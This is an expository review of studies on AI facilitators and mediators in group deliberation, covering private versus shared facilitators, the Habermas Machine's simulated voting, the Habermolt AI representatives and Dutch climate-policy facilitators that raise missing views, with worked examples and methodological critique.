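Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference was in the feeling of collaborating with the facilitator, at 0.56 points on a five-point scale, followed by how well it encouraged people to share information, at 0.43. The smallest were for its summaries and its counterarguments, at 0.25 each. Some people with private facilitators disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". Ratings of the group's own discussion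 didn't differ between groups with a shared facilitator, private facilitators or no facilitator.

Their complaint has a practical side. Suppose the group is leaning towards A. The instructions for a private devil's-advocate message tell the model to build its case on the attributes that its own member holds. Ben's facilitator may therefore ask him to think again about funding and interdisciplinarity, where his sheet shows B is exceptional. Carla's may point her to research coverage, where C is exceptional. Both are now reconsidering the candidates they arrived with. The group learns useful facts if they explain why. Otherwise, Ana sees two people lose enthusiasm for A without knowing that the facilitators played a part.

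Private messages can also make one argument look like several. If the same model gives Ben and Carla the same reason separately and each repeats it in the chat, Ana hears it from two people who seem to have thought of it independently. As Córdova and colleagues note, earlier research found that information is more persuasive when others in the group confirm it. With a shared facilitator, everyone would know where the argument came from. Nobody has yet checked whether members with private facilitators pass on their arguments. Checking would require comparing all three private threads with the group chat, because the chat alone doesn't show the private messages.

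Private messages do have advantages when a public one might embarrass someone. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (2022), Do, Kong and colleagues tested a chat agent that encouraged people who contributed little. They compared public with private messages, and messages to a named person with messages to everyone. In a further version, the agent asked another member to approach the quiet person. According to Córdova and colleagues, private nudges worked better than public ones in that study, but participants found them less transparent. Some of the people GPT-4o singled out in the city study would probably have preferred a private message.

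The facilitators in the hiring study sent too few nudges to test this. Far more participants saw a nudge when the facilitator was shared, but only because all three group members see a shared facilitator's nudges. If no group got more than one nudge, the shared facilitators nudged about 27 people and the private ones about 30.

A facilitator can also receive messages privately and post them publicly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. In one version, the junior could send an objection to the model, which paraphrased it and posted it as its own. The model also posted counterarguments it had generated, so that the seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from a person.

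The hidden channel got juniors to contribute more, but they felt less satisfied and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, less safe about speaking up. One possible reason is that a junior whose point appears under the model's name gets no credit for it, can't easily defend it and has to watch the seniors dismiss it as machine-made. The arrangement is also unfair to the seniors, who may dismiss a colleague's sincere objection because they think it came from a machine.

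### Arguing against the group

A blind devil's advocate has to make a strong case for a candidate without knowing whether that candidate is any good. Suppose that A is the right candidate, that groups are equally likely to lean towards A, B or C, and that the model picks one of the other two at random. When the group leans towards A, the model always argues for a wrong candidate. When the group leans towards B or C, it argues for A half of the time, so overall it argues for the right candidate in only one case out of three.

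In practice the model should do somewhat better, because it can use the ratings members have already posted. Even so, how people respond to its case probably matters more than the case itself. If Carla has to explain why she still prefers C to A, she may look at her sheet again and notice the collaborations. But a group that takes the model's case as a recommendation might switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The published results don't show how often either happened.

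Earlier evidence for this kind of message is mixed. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group received a recommendation from a prediction program that was often wrong, especially about Black defendants with few earlier offences. A devil's advocate running on the older GPT-3.5 then argued against either the majority's view or the program's recommendation.

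Challenging the majority, as the facilitators in the hiring study do, had no significant effect on how well the groups used the recommendations. Groups used them better when the model challenged the program and also replied to what members wrote. These groups performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

In the study with seniors and juniors, by contrast, people liked the model's own counterarguments. Lee and colleagues had it post one after every eight turns, usually as a question, and found that this made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. A junior interviewed for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said that thanks to the model "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw no point in the extra effort if the group was going to make the same decision anyway. The hiring study doesn't show whether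 devil's-advocate messages improve the decision, because its facilitators mixed them with summaries and nudges, and no group got only one kind.

### Why the two studies may differ

| | City study | Hiring study |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 3 |
| First preferences | All for the same wrong city | One for each candidate |
| How to judge the options | "Reasonable criteria" | Most exceptional ratings wins |
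| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it posts | Every 90 seconds, or when a member tags it | When a rating exceeds 70 |
| Argues against the favourite | No | Yes |
| Pay | $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 if all three are right |
| A group counts as correct if | Most members report the right city | All members vote for the right candidate |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |

Unfacilitated groups did about equally well in the two studies but failed in different ways. In the city study, a group counted as correct if a majority of its members picked the right city, but the majority usually picked a wrong one. In the hiring study, 23 of the 31 unsuccessful groups had split.

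Only the hiring study found a gain, and the main reason may well be that facilitators mostly help groups to agree. Winning over the last doubter could turn a failure into a success in that study, but it would not change the result in the city study, where the majority had already decided it.

Another difference is that participants in the city study reported what their group had decided, while those in the hiring study cast their own votes. Group members can agree about what their group decided even if some of them disagree with the decision.

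The bonus alone can't explain the gain, because groups without a facilitator could earn it too. But it could make a facilitator more effective. When a summary shows one candidate ahead, a member who still has doubts can earn $1.50 by voting for that candidate. Participants in the city study had no financial reason to agree with their group. Paying each member for their own correct vote would remove the incentive to agree.

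The members' first preferences may matter just as much. Ana, Ben and Carla disagree from the start, so they have to give reasons, and one of them already argues for the right candidate. Five people who all favour Myloria have nothing to argue about, so a devil's advocate might have been most useful there, but GPT-4o was not instructed to act as one. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving all members the same wrong favourite would make their task harder.

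The rule for judging the options could also explain part of the difference. The hiring groups can see which candidate is ahead from a list of exceptional ratings, while the city groups have to decide how much each pro and con matters. GPT-5 may also have written better messages than GPT-4o, or sent them at better moments.

No experiment has varied any of these features while holding the others fixed, and doing so would take many groups. Suppose that devil's-advocate messages account for half of the gain in the hiring study, so that without them 45% of groups would choose correctly instead of 57%. An experiment would need about 270 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, nearly six times as many as the hiring study had.

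## The Habermas Machine: a mediator that reads every opinion and simulates the vote

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, reads everyone's opinion, drafts statements for the whole group, and chooses among them by predicting how each member would vote. People write only to the model, whereas in the city and hiring studies a model joined a conversation between people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on political questions with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the starting point for most later work on models that write a group's common position. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and call it a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each side privately before making a proposal.

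Political theorists criticised the design in 2025, and several of its builders discussed its weaknesses in a January 2026 paper. In May 2026 another team described Habermolt, a public website where AI representatives write the opinions and cast the votes for people who aren't there.

### What members write and what they see

Groups usually had five members and took about an hour over three questions, such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each question had six steps:

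1. Each member writes a private opinion in five minutes. The average length was 65 words.
2. The system drafts several group statements, and members rate and rank them.
3. The software counts the rankings and shows everyone the winner.
4. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and members rate and rank those.
6. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

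Members also rated how much they agreed with a short position on each question, once before the first question and again after the last. The researchers used these ratings to measure whether opinions had changed. They list the opinions and critiques as the models' inputs, but not the ratings.

The Habermas Machine has access to every opinion and critique, while members see only the group statements, which they know an algorithm wrote. They learn what another member thinks only if the model includes it in a statement, and they can't tell whose view it was. This protects members' anonymity better than a group chat would, but if the model leaves out someone's best argument, only that person can notice.

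Everyone reads the same statements, as with a shared facilitator, but these statements are content interventions because they propose an answer to the question. In a published session on compulsory voting, the statement recommended that the government raise turnout without coercion, an idea no member had suggested.

### How the software holds an election

Each statement that members see has already won a simulated election. One language model, the drafting model, writes 16 candidate statements. A much smaller one, the prediction model, takes one member's opinion at a time and estimates how much that member would agree with each draft. The software turns each member's scores into a ranking and counts the rankings as votes to pick a winner. It then repeats the process to produce several statements for the members to choose from.

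The researchers trained the prediction model on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred statement. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two statements' scores determines the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring statement. In the model's usual form, that probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point.

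Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla discuss the voting age, and there are only three drafts. "Lower" gives 16-year-olds the vote in all elections, "Trial" gives it to them in local elections first, and "Keep" leaves the age at 18 but adds politics lessons in schools. The prediction model expects these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lower | Trial | Keep |
| Ben | Trial | Keep | Lower |
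| Carla | Keep | Trial | Lower |

Each draft has one first place, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The system instead uses the Schulze method, a Condorcet method like the one in the leader elections. Ben and Carla prefer Trial to Lower, and Ana and Ben prefer Trial to Keep, so Trial wins both comparisons 2–1 and is the group's choice.

If the drafts beat each other in a circle, as the clinic sites did, the Schulze method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. Suppose in a group of nine, Lower beats Trial 7–2, Trial beats Keep 6–3, and Keep beats Lower 5–4. The chain from Lower through Trial to Keep has a strength of 6, while Keep's victory over Lower has a strength of 5, so Lower wins. In a group of three, every victory in such a circle is 2–1, so the drafts tie and a further rule is needed.

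The method also handles near-duplicates, which are likely when one model writes 16 drafts from the same opinions. Suppose three of five members want a trial and the other two want Keep. The model has worded Trial in three ways, and each of its supporters ranks a different wording first. If only first choices counted, Keep would win with two votes. In the Schulze count, each wording of Trial beats Keep 3–2, as long as all three supporters prefer any trial to none.

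### One wrong prediction

Ben might write, "You can work and pay tax at 16, so it's unfair to have no say. But I knew nothing about politics at that age." He means that a local trial would be a good start. The prediction model could easily treat his second sentence as the main point and rank Keep first.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's ranking | Trial, Keep, Lower | Keep, Trial, Lower |
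| Trial against Keep | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Trial against Lower | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Keep against Lower | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Winner | Trial | Keep |

Because the model swapped two neighbouring places in one person's predicted ranking, the group gets a statement for keeping the voting age at 18. If the members had ranked the drafts themselves, they would have chosen the draft proposing the trial.

The real procedure gives Ben some protection, because he ranks several statements himself and can object in his critique, which the prediction model then takes as input. But members can vote only on drafts that have won a simulated election. If the model mispredicts Ben's preferences in the same way every time, a draft he would prefer may never reach him.

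### Drafting, predicting and counting

The system could shape the result at each of these steps. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the fairness of all three.

Drafting leaves the model the most freedom. If no draft proposes a trial, the simulated vote can't select one, even with perfect predictions and a perfect count. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts varied or representative. They suggest that the set of drafts should reflect the group's views in proportion, while individual drafts lean in different directions.

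Prediction errors matter most when they repeatedly affect the same people. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of someone who writes non-standard English or has trouble putting a view into words. That person's vote counts fully, but the software may cast it for the wrong draft. A larger model won't necessarily help. The small model trained for this task predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model that was only prompted. Tessler and colleagues propose letting members see and correct their predicted rankings, or having the system ask them a question when a prediction is uncertain. Ben could then move Trial back to first place in a few seconds.

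The count is the easiest step to check, since anyone with the rankings can repeat it, but the choice of counting rule affects which draft wins. Suppose three of five members rank the drafts Lower, Trial, Keep, and two rank them Keep, Trial, Lower. The Schulze method picks Lower, which beats each of the others 3–2. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would pick Trial, because nobody ranks it last.

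An earlier version of the system, from 2022, added up predicted agreement scores, and its designers also tried a rule that considered only the member who disagreed most. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the Habermas Machine for a utilitarian idea of fairness, in which the aim is to maximise the group's total satisfaction. That criticism fits the 2022 version better than the current one, which uses only the order of each person's preferences. Carla therefore gains nothing by exaggerating her dislike of Lower, which she already ranks last. The disadvantage is that a strong objection counts no more than a mild one.

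### Compared with a human mediator

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, without a critique stage, and preferred the system's 56% of the time.

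They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105, and length affected every rating. But the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

A separate panel of 155 people judged the system's statements to be clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues also list perceived fairness as an advantage in their summary, but the panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

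The critiques made a larger difference. In three further samples totalling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people were just favouring a text they had worked on, the researchers ran another 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some revised statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

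### How far positions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side. If 80% agree with a position and 20% disagree, the score is 60. The score rose by about eight points on average in the three main samples. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by up to 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority on every fifth question. In the first sample, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

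After the discussions, participants reported that their view had stayed the same in 60% of cases and had moved closer to the group's in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of cases, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.

In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but got no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views, but members couldn't reply to each other. The comparison shows that the mediated procedure increases agreement more than reading four other opinions does. No groups held a conversation, so the comparison can't show whether the procedure increases agreement more than an hour of talking would.

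### The weight of the minority

The researchers also tested whether the statements favoured the majority. They used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Treating these numbers as coordinates, they drew a line for each question from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and measured where each opinion and statement fell along it.

Suppose the majority's opinions average 10 on this line and the minority's average 0. A statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, the actual average before the critiques, and one at 6.4 gives it 0.36, the actual average afterward. The minority made up 29% of the members on average, so its weight matched its share of the group in the first statements and exceeded it in the revised ones. One likely reason is that the minority had more to object to in the first statements, which suited the majority.

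The measure is fairly rough. A person's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how they rated the position. The measure also shows only where a statement stands between yes and no, so it wouldn't detect whether a statement included the minority's conclusion but left out its reasons.

Members moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The extra weight the text gave to the minority evidently didn't stop people from leaving it.

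### The citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in three weekly online sessions of an hour each. All groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
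| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Opinions on Brexit didn't move at all.

Such shifts could mean that the models steered participants, since the same models served every group. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards a position also moved further towards it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the models didn't cause the shifts.

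That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The estimated relationship was positive, and its margin of error includes effects about twice as large as the estimate. The test also relies on differences between groups, so it would miss a lean that affected all of them about equally. The assembly had no control condition, and people may become more sympathetic to shorter prison lists after thinking about prisons for 15 minutes, regardless of what a model writes.

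### Does agreeing with the statement mean agreeing?

A well-written statement can win approval from people who still disagree about the policy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some members may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, even if it doesn't fully match their view. Their 2026 paper uses "common ground" to mean anything that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, including a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

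This is a reasonable aim, but it makes high endorsement weaker evidence that people would support the policy. The position ratings are better evidence, and they changed much less. Researchers could test how much of the endorsement comes from style by having a model polish the human mediators' statements without changing their content, then running the comparison again.

The data give some support to the worry that people move towards text a model wrote. Members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved closer to the others' starting positions. The statement may have persuaded them, or they may have endorsed it because their views were already shifting. Tessler and colleagues found similar movement when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people converge more because of the procedure than because of anything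 special about the model. Participants reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure, though they couldn't have reported an influence they didn't notice.

### Deliberation without conversation

Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the system "deliberation without citizens" in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025). They object that members never defend a view to each other or hear a reply, so any change of mind comes from a calculation of what members will find acceptable. At a public talk in 2025, the political philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people reason together or merely refines what they already share. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative".

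In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues defend the private format because members can be frank without worrying what the others will think. They accept that it may weaken trust and empathy, which matter more for settling a conflict than for agreeing on a document's text. They leave open whether people who have never spoken to each other will stand by the result when someone has to carry it out. They also suggest having a human facilitator edit the system's drafts before the group sees them, which would preserve the group's conversation.

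Other critics object to making agreement the goal. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), points out that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine's process can't end by finding that the sides are irreconcilable. That is true of the tested procedure, which ends with a choice between two statements, but the design doesn't require it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the system describe where people disagree. Tessler and colleagues also stress that the statements are proposals people can reject, and that the system shouldn't make binding policy.

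Rejecting a statement may be harder in a much larger group. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking the approval of very many people could produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check a summary of 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in two more rounds. Residents could inspect the text at every level. But if one person at every table opposes a proposal and each table's statement leaves that out, the later rounds would have no record of those 100 objections.

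The experiments also had no political stakes. If the result mattered, Carla might write a more extreme opinion than she holds to move the drafts closer to her view. Tessler and colleagues say the system relies on people being sincere, and that nobody yet knows what the best dishonest strategy would be or how to detect it.

### Habermolt: representatives that write and vote

The Habermas Machine predicts Ben's vote, but Ben still writes his own opinion and ranks the finalists. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent can do both for him. The agent interviews him, stores what it learns in a text file and looks for open debates at intervals he sets. When it joins one, it writes an opinion in his name. It can also read all the other opinions, propose a group statement and rank everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner, and the result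 can change whenever somebody joins or makes an edit.

By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.75, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.65. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer files on users didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic replaces the information it has about the user, though they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews to compare.

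If they are right, the vote can't correct the problem. A default view that appears in dozens of opinions looks like broad support, and the agents that then rank the statements share that default.

Low and colleagues also tested how well the winning statements represented the agents' users, but the judges were two language models, not the users themselves. One judge chose Habermolt's statements over those from a single request to a model in 62% of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 93%. The judges differed even more on statements that a model wrote with instructions to be specific. One chose these over the ordinary ones in 26% of cases and the other in 87%, so it's hard to conclude much about representation from either judge. Both rated the specific statements as more useful to a policymaker than Habermolt's, which were fairly vague.

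Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to be wrong. Of 91 users with an agent on the site's own system, eight had ever revised an opinion. Some corrections soften a claim, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others add a view the agent had left out.

Correcting the agent's memory changes what it writes in future, but not what it has already written elsewhere. Each agent had contributed about 15 opinions on average, so a user who finds one mistake may have to check the other 14 by hand.

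## Climate-policy discussions in the Netherlands: the facilitator's style and the direction of opinion change

People in groups that used the Habermas Machine moved towards the majority more often than away from it. If most groups in a consultation start out leaning the same way, these shifts can make the participants as a whole more one-sided. In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues tested a facilitator designed to prevent this by raising views that a group lacks. When students discussed two Dutch climate policies, fewer of them moved further in their group's initial direction with this facilitator than with one that looked for common ground. Only 16 students took part, so the experiment's design is more useful than its numerical results.

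### Why a group that leans one way tends to lean further

In *group polarisation*, people who already lean one way come to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it together. Fulay and Roy (2025) note in *The Empty Chair* that researchers have documented it in settings including jury decisions, negotiation and risk-taking. At one event in Colorado, liberals moved further left on three political issues and conservatives moved further right. If the members of each group had simply met in the middle, the group averages would not have changed, so something else must have moved them.

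Psychologists have two standard explanations. The first is that people who favour a policy mostly know reasons in its favour, so a discussion among them gives each person more reasons for what they already thought. The second is that people notice which view dominates in the group and move towards it, because they conclude that the group is probably right or want it to accept them.

An accurate summary can make the first problem worse. In this invented example, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva discuss whether the law should require homeowners to insulate their houses. Each person's position is the number of arguments in favour they have in mind, minus the number against.

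| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Before | After the chat | After the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | lower bills, less gas | cost | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Ben | less gas, warmer rooms | cost | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Carla | warmer rooms, jobs | cost | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Dan | jobs, lower bills | cost | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Eva | lower bills | cost, too few installers | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Average | | | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2 |

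In the chat, Ana posts the argument about bills, Ben the one about gas, Carla the one about warmer rooms, Dan the one about jobs and Eva the one about the shortage of installers. Nobody posts the argument about cost, which all five already have in mind. They are busy typing, so each takes in only the message before their own. Ana, who posted first, takes in Eva's, which came last. This already doubles the average. The facilitator then lists all five posted arguments, and everyone reads the list and ends up with four arguments for the law and two against.

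The facilitator passed on every posted argument and added none of its own. It also didn't repeat a number that could act as an anchor, which may have happened in the charity study. But the list of arguments it passed on was lopsided, and even Eva now supports the law.

Comparison with the other members could add to the effect. If the summary also shows that four members are in favour and one is against, Eva learns that no other member shares her position.

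Two more arguments against the law, both new to all five, would bring everyone back to 0. Xia and colleagues designed their facilitator to supply such arguments.

### Looking for common ground, or for missing views

One of the two policies would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance. The other would expand offshore wind power in the North Sea. Surveys had found both highly divisive in the Netherlands.

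Xia and colleagues randomly divided students from a master's course into four groups of four. Each student attended two sessions, with a different facilitator and a different policy each time, and the order varied. A session had five rounds. In each round, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, and then the software froze the chat for half a minute while the facilitator posted its message. The students stated their positions and reasons in a survey before the first round and after the last.

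Both facilitators were shared and ran on DeepSeek-V4, a model that researchers can run on their own computers. The facilitators could search a collection of documents with evidence for and against each policy.

The *supportive* facilitator had instructions to identify common ground and remaining disagreements, look up relevant evidence, and suggest a compromise or a next step. The *deliberative* facilitator followed a longer procedure:

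1. It compares the chat with a set of profiles and picks the person whose view is most clearly missing. To create the profiles, the researchers sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people in a national climate survey into clusters. A language model then described each cluster as one person with attitudes, motives and arguments.
2. It looks at the chat from that person's perspective and finds points that he or she would dispute.
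3. It searches the documents for evidence on those points.
4. It posts a card that introduces the person and explains why the view is absent, followed by counterarguments.

The facilitator also kept a record of the people and arguments it had already mentioned, so that each round would bring something new. Fulay and Roy's earlier system raised missing perspectives too, but only after the discussion had ended. The facilitator's messages don't automatically oppose the group's favourite, as the devil's-advocate messages in the hiring study did, but they usually will in a like-minded group, where the missing view is most likely to be the opposing one.

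As Xia and colleagues describe it, the facilitators received the chat but not members' answers to the opening survey. The deliberative facilitator therefore had to infer from the chat which views were missing, and it couldn't distinguish a view that nobody held from one that somebody held but didn't mention. If Eva never mentions her doubts, the card may explain to her group why her view is absent.

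Both styles involve content interventions, because the supportive facilitator also cited evidence and proposed compromises. The experiment did not include a facilitator that only summarises, like the one in the insulation example.

### Who moved, and in which direction

Xia and colleagues checked whether each person's second answer had moved in the direction the group's average leaned at the start, and whether the average itself had moved further that way. They used averages because they had chosen not to ask the groups for a joint decision, thinking it might suppress minority views.

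If four members start at +2, +1, +1 and −1 on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), their average is +0.75, so the group leans in favour. If the opponent then moves from −1 to +1, the average rises to +1.25 and she counts as having moved towards the group's extreme. A supporter who moves from +2 to +3 counts in the same way, even though this move drives the members apart and the opponent's brings them closer together. The opponent's move would look like progress on the consensus score from the charity study, but Xia and colleagues count it as polarisation.

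Fewer people moved in their group's initial direction with the deliberative facilitator than with the other one, and more kept their original position. The number who moved against their group's direction didn't differ significantly between the two. The deliberative facilitator therefore seems to have influenced individuals mainly by keeping them at their original position.

Most group averages became more moderate with the deliberative facilitator. With the supportive one, two of the four group averages became more extreme, most notably in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Xia and colleagues report the direction of these shifts but no effect sizes.

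Four groups per facilitator are too few to rule out chance. Even if none of the groups with the deliberative facilitator became more extreme, the comparison would be two groups against none. If two of the eight groups became more extreme for reasons unrelated to the facilitator, there would be a 43% chance that both had the same facilitator (12 of the 28 possible pairs).

The starting positions also differed between the two conditions, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A group that starts near the end of the scale has much more room to become moderate than to become more extreme. They reasonably call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive".

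The study used the supportive facilitator as its control condition, so every group had a facilitator. The same results could arise if only the deliberative facilitator had an effect, reducing the polarisation that happens anyway, or if only the supportive one did, increasing it. The warning that searching for common ground can push groups further towards an extreme is plausible, but supporting it would require a comparison with groups that had no facilitator.

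### Did more balanced arguments make the difference?

After each session, participants rated how the facilitator had affected the range of arguments and the pressure to go along with the group. Each rating is the average of the answers to four questions.

| | Supportive | Deliberative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the arguments | 3.98 | 5.17 | 1.19 |
| Reducing comparison with other members | 3.86 | 4.50 | 0.64 |

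The difference for arguments is nearly twice as large. Xia and colleagues conclude that the deliberative facilitator worked mainly by balancing the pool of arguments, and less by making it easier to disagree. They suggest this may be because a simulated person has less social influence than an actual group member.

The ratings are good evidence of how participants experienced the two facilitators. They would have counted against the explanation if participants hadn't noticed any new arguments. But a facilitator that posts new counterarguments every three minutes will be rated highly for introducing them, whether or not they affect anyone's opinion. The two differences also come from different questions, and the wording alone could make one larger.

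Participants also rated the deliberative facilitator higher for providing information and for helping them understand other opinions, while they rated the supportive one higher for finding common ground. As in the charity study, each facilitator scored higher on what it was designed to do. Ratings of respect and empathy hardly differed.

The researchers could check whether the people who noticed more balanced arguments also changed their opinions less. Even a clear link wouldn't show that the arguments were the cause, since someone whose opinion held steady for other reasons might credit the arguments afterwards. A better test would vary the two influences separately. One facilitator could post the missing arguments without attributing them to anyone, and another could report how many Dutch people hold the missing view without giving their reasons. If only the first kept groups' opinions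 from moving further, that would support the argument explanation.

In a much larger Finnish experiment in April 2026, 470 students in 86 groups, each led by a trained human facilitator, drafted recommendations on the use of AI in higher education (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*). The experiment separately varied the use of AI for learning about the topic and for integrating members' viewpoints (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*), but the researchers have not yet published the effects.

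### Is it neutral to add a missing argument?

Organisers of public deliberations already supply arguments. In a deliberative poll, they survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that people often consider this kind of influence beneficial. If the briefing can include an argument against compulsory insulation, it's hard to see why a facilitator shouldn't mention that argument 20 minutes later to a group that has overlooked it.

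Some systems that aim to be neutral do something similar. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) call their Stanford platform's approach "neutral and observational". But when its software privately encourages someone to speak, it can suggest the arguments the group has discussed least.

In an earlier Finnish trial with 671 participants, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues compared automated moderation with human moderators, both online and face to face. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. This result is reassuring about automated moderation as a whole, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suggested arguments.

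Chance also determines who is in a group. If one more opponent had joined Ana's group, the missing arguments might have come up without any help. Even a facilitator that uses only what members have posted affects them, as the summary in the example did.

This is a good case for adding arguments, but a weaker one for calling the practice neutral. Adding an argument about the decision is a content intervention, no matter how many people in a survey have made that argument. Somebody also has to decide which arguments are missing, and that choice determines where the group ends up. One more argument against the law would leave Ana's group at +1, two would take it to 0 and three to −1. In the Dutch experiment, the additions depended on how the researchers clustered the survey, which documents they collected and which person the model picked. Xia and colleagues warn that models may be biased when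 they select and simulate these people.

A rule that treats every group alike can still favour one side. Suppose 100 groups discuss wind power, with 80 leaning in favour and 20 against, and the facilitator moves each group's average one point towards the middle. Average support then falls by 0.6 points, because 80 groups move down and only 20 move up. The facilitator has steered the groups against wind power without being instructed to oppose it. The organisers could reply that discussion would otherwise have exaggerated the groups' leanings, but they would have to show this, because the 80 groups may have had good reasons to favour wind power.

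A facilitator can also ask participants for a missing argument instead of supplying it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours prompts that raise neglected aspects of a debate but leave the substantive choices to participants. Similarly, Alsobay and colleagues kept GPT-4o from recommending a city so that groups would feel the decision was theirs.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a private version of this approach with 1,173 people. Before a group discussion, a model spent seven minutes asking each person what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. People who asked it for facts were expected to look them up themselves. The researchers had the same model score the quality of the discussions. Groups whose members had talked with the model scored 0.31 standard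 deviations higher than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video, and the benefit was largest where members disagreed.

Questions can also make people less extreme, even when they aren't about the other side's case. In an experiment in *Beyond argumentation*, a model asked people to spell out arguments for their view on a gun regulation. Extreme positions moderated more than after reflective writing. An unbalanced pool of arguments can't easily explain that, because nobody supplied arguments from the other side.

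Asking a group for opposing arguments only works if someone in the group can think of them. If a facilitator asks Ana's group what an opponent would say, Eva can bring up the installers, but the group will probably still miss the two arguments that none of its five members has heard. To cover those, the organisers could treat the facilitator's additions like briefing materials. They could have people on both sides vet a list of arguments in advance, give every group the same list, and publish it.

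## Models told to favour one side: evidence from conversations and real election campaigns

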